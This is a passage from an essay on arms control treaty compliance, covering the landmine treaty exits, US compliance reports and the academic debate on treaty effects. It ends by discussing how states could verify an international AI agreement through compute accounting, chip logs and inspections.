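Russia complied while inspections continued and cheated once they ended, but relations between the two countries were worsening throughout, which could explain both the refusal of inspectors and the violations. The Soviet comparison is more persuasive because the same government, Mikhail Gorbachev's, kept an inspected treaty and broke an uninspected one in the same years. Inspections may not be the only reason for that difference, though, since missiles are much easier to count than microbes and Gorbachev wanted the missile cuts for economic reasons.

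### The landmine ban: leaving by the rules

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on June 27, 2025, that they would leave the 1997 landmine treaty. Finland followed on July 10 and Poland on August 20, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each exit took effect six months later, the last on February 20, 2026 (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)). Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

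The five had good records. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply, so a forecast made in 2020 from past conduct would have rated them among the parties most likely to keep the treaty. Their security changed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but fear of Russia does not fully explain why they left, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in.

The landmine treaty has lost only a small share of its members. It had 166 parties in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Lebanon has joined since, and 162 parties remain after the withdrawals (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). But a country that faces no invasion gives up almost nothing by keeping the ban, so its continued membership is weak evidence that the treaty can hold under pressure.

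Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a party is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, explain that the other five left while they still lawfully could. The clause gave countries near Russia a reason to leave early, the opposite of what its drafters must have wanted.

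In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion when Ukraine joined. The other parties rejected this in December, and Landmine Monitor calls the move unlawful. Delval and Rogers also find the argument hard to defend, because the treaty exists to restrain armies in wartime. The United States had used much the same legal argument in 2023, when it suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe after Russia had left it. The US case was stronger because that treaty depended on a balance between two sides, and one of them had left.

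The United States, in contrast to Ukraine, largely followed the landmine ban for about two decades without joining it. Abramson reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the policy in a memo of December 2, 2025. A memo was enough because the United States was not bound by the treaty. A member would at least have had to give six months' notice before withdrawing.

Six months' notice of withdrawal gives an army plenty of warning, but it is short for AI development. Training a frontier model can take several months, so a government that gave notice could have a training run ready by the time other governments had worked out a response, and perhaps a banned model soon afterwards. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires only three to four months' notice.

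### One party as judge

American law requires the government to report to Congress by April 15 each year on how well countries keep their arms control agreements (Loftis, 2020, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*). The State Department writes the report with other agencies. Officials first establish what a treaty requires, then compare that with intelligence, inspection results, public information and the other country's statements.

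The US State Department's annual report on arms control compliance uses "violation" only when the department has determined that a state broke a binding duty. If the facts or the law are uncertain, the department records a "compliance concern". For promises that are not legally binding, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". In the 2025 edition, it finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and lists concerns about China and Iran. These categories are more careful than a percentage, such as the scores that researchers in Toronto give the G7, because they keep doubtful cases separate from violations.

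The weakness of the State Department's compliance reports is that the United States judges itself as well as other countries. Like earlier editions, the 2025 edition finds the United States in compliance with all its obligations. Much of the evidence is secret, so readers have to take the findings on trust. In *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 edition for blaming others with little evidence. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the next edition as "information noise" (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

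Washington's past accusations have varied in reliability. It was right about the Soviet biological programme, as Yeltsin confirmed. But in 1981 it accused Moscow of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain", and scientists later found that many of the samples were bee droppings.

A recent dispute with China shows how hard such charges are to assess. On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear test explosions (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials date one test to 2020, but TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the public compliance report of April 2025 did not mention it. China called the charge "outright lies" and a pretext for new American tests,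 according to an AFP story on Space War. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was in a classified annex all along or officials changed their minds.

An international inspectorate is more credible, though it also has limits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Just over five months later, a Russian-developed nerve agent poisoned a former spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The inspectors had correctly checked the declared weapons, but that could not rule out undeclared ones.

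### Do treaties change what states do?

Scholars of international law have debated treaty compliance for more than thirty years. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, because governments negotiate treaties that suit them, officials follow the rules by routine, and most feel obliged to. They attributed most lapses to unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, and the time it takes to change policy. They therefore favored clearer rules, more openness and technical help over sanctions, which they considered seldom worthwhile.

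George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was because most treaties require little. They judged treaties by *depth*, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it.

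A simplified version of their logic fits in one line. A state that cares only about its own payoff cheats if

g > p × L

where g is what it gains by cheating, p is the probability that others catch it, and L is what it loses if they do. Suppose that p is 20 percent and L is 30, so the expected loss is 6. A shallow treaty, where cheating brings a gain of 2, survives. A deep treaty, where it brings 10, does not, unless better inspections raise p above a third or a harsher penalty raises L above 50. A compliance rate of 97 percent is therefore no guide to a new treaty that asks for more.

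The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this account much better than it fits Chayes and Chayes's, because the ban was clear and the Soviet Union could have stopped. Their explanation works better for the dozens of small states that never submit their yearly biological reports, many of which probably lack staff more than willingness.

Both sides still had to deal with self-selection. If the states that sign a treaty already meant to do what it requires, their compliance isn't evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to follow an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting payments for trade and other current transactions if they had formally accepted it. Jana von Stein reanalysed the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons to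 sign, such as a government's existing commitment to open markets. Most of the apparent effect disappeared. The IMF had also encouraged countries to wait until they were ready before accepting the rule, so acceptance largely identified countries that were already prepared to comply.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing countries that were similar except for the commitment, and they still found an effect. The two methods rely on different assumptions about factors missing from the data, and neither side could prove that its assumptions were right. The dispute also concerns money, where a breach is public and markets can react within days, so it applies only partly to secret weapons programmes.

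The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, they spent ten years searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records, and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other areas, including security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman also recommend these mechanisms to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

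These results fit arms control poorly because a statistical study needs many countries, some inside the treaty and some outside, and New START had only two parties. The large studies therefore mostly cover subjects such as human rights and the environment. The finding also concerns treaties' effects rather than compliance. All parties can obey a treaty that changes nothing, and a treaty can affect countries that never joined, as the landmine ban may have influenced the United States.

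### What inspectors of an AI treaty would check

If a state's general record is a weak guide, much depends on whether others could see it cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the think tank RAND and elsewhere, is the fullest treatment of this question for AI. It covers only large-scale activity, which it defines as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. An agreement might, for example, require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

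To verify such a rule, inspectors would have to confirm four things:

- The developer built the model the way it says it did.
- The model passes the required tests.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work on the side.
- The country has no hidden data centres.

A cheater will pick whichever of these is easiest to get around, so the system is only as strong as its weakest part.

The third point is a matter of accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the declared work accounts for only 15 million, the remaining 6.6 million would be enough to run about 3,000 chips for the whole period, which is large-scale use by the paper's definition. The chips may have been idle, but power meters could help check that, because busy chips draw more electricity.

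Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points on its own.

| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected log of their work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
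| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured use with declared use and rerun samples of the work | Needs separate trusted computers, and some technical problems have no solution yet |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
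| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for third parties to check |

The last three need no new technology and could start with little preparation. The paper concludes that a cheater could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers would have to design tamper-proof enclosures, find ways to detect faked records and test all of it against skilled attackers. Much of the equipment did not exist when the paper came out in July 2025.

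Secrecy is another obstacle, and the United States cited it as one reason for rejecting biological weapons inspections. Model weights and training methods are worth billions, and an inspector who can read them could steal them. The researchers therefore want devices that report only whether a rule is being followed. They also warn that a badly designed system could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

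Verification would still miss some violations, because a small model, or a few copies of a stolen frontier model, needs far fewer chips than the system could reliably track. Large-scale training is like missiles, which are big and countable, while small-scale use is more like microbes. Verification also can't make up for inadequate rules. If the required tests miss a dangerous ability, a country can pass every inspection and still release a model that has it.

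### Verification or reputation

Reputation is supposed to deter cheating, because a state that breaks one promise will find fewer partners for the next. George Downs and Michael Jones questioned this in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), arguing that a state has a separate reputation for each kind of agreement and that a breach in one area does limited damage in others. The record supports their argument. Nearly four years after accusing the Soviet Union of violating the biological weapons ban, the United States signed a new missile treaty with it in 1987, relying on inspections instead of trust.

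Baker and colleagues also start from the premise that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot confirm that rivals are doing the same. American policy favours verification, at least in principle. DiNanno reminded senators in March 2026 that, as a nominee the year before, he had promised to seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). The current US–China talks on AI have produced no means of verification.

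An AI treaty would need enforcement as well as verification. Baker and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks and mostly leave enforcement aside. They note that the IAEA also verifies compliance but refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. That second step failed with North Korea. China and the United States both have vetoes on the council, so it could not punish either of them under an AI treaty that copied this arrangement.

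Inspections also need continuing consent, which Russia withdrew under New START. But a refusal is hard to hide, and the parties to an AI treaty could agree in advance to treat it as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The United States took almost six months to declare a violation after Russia turned its inspectors away. It took nearly nine years to declare a Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban, which did not provide for inspections.
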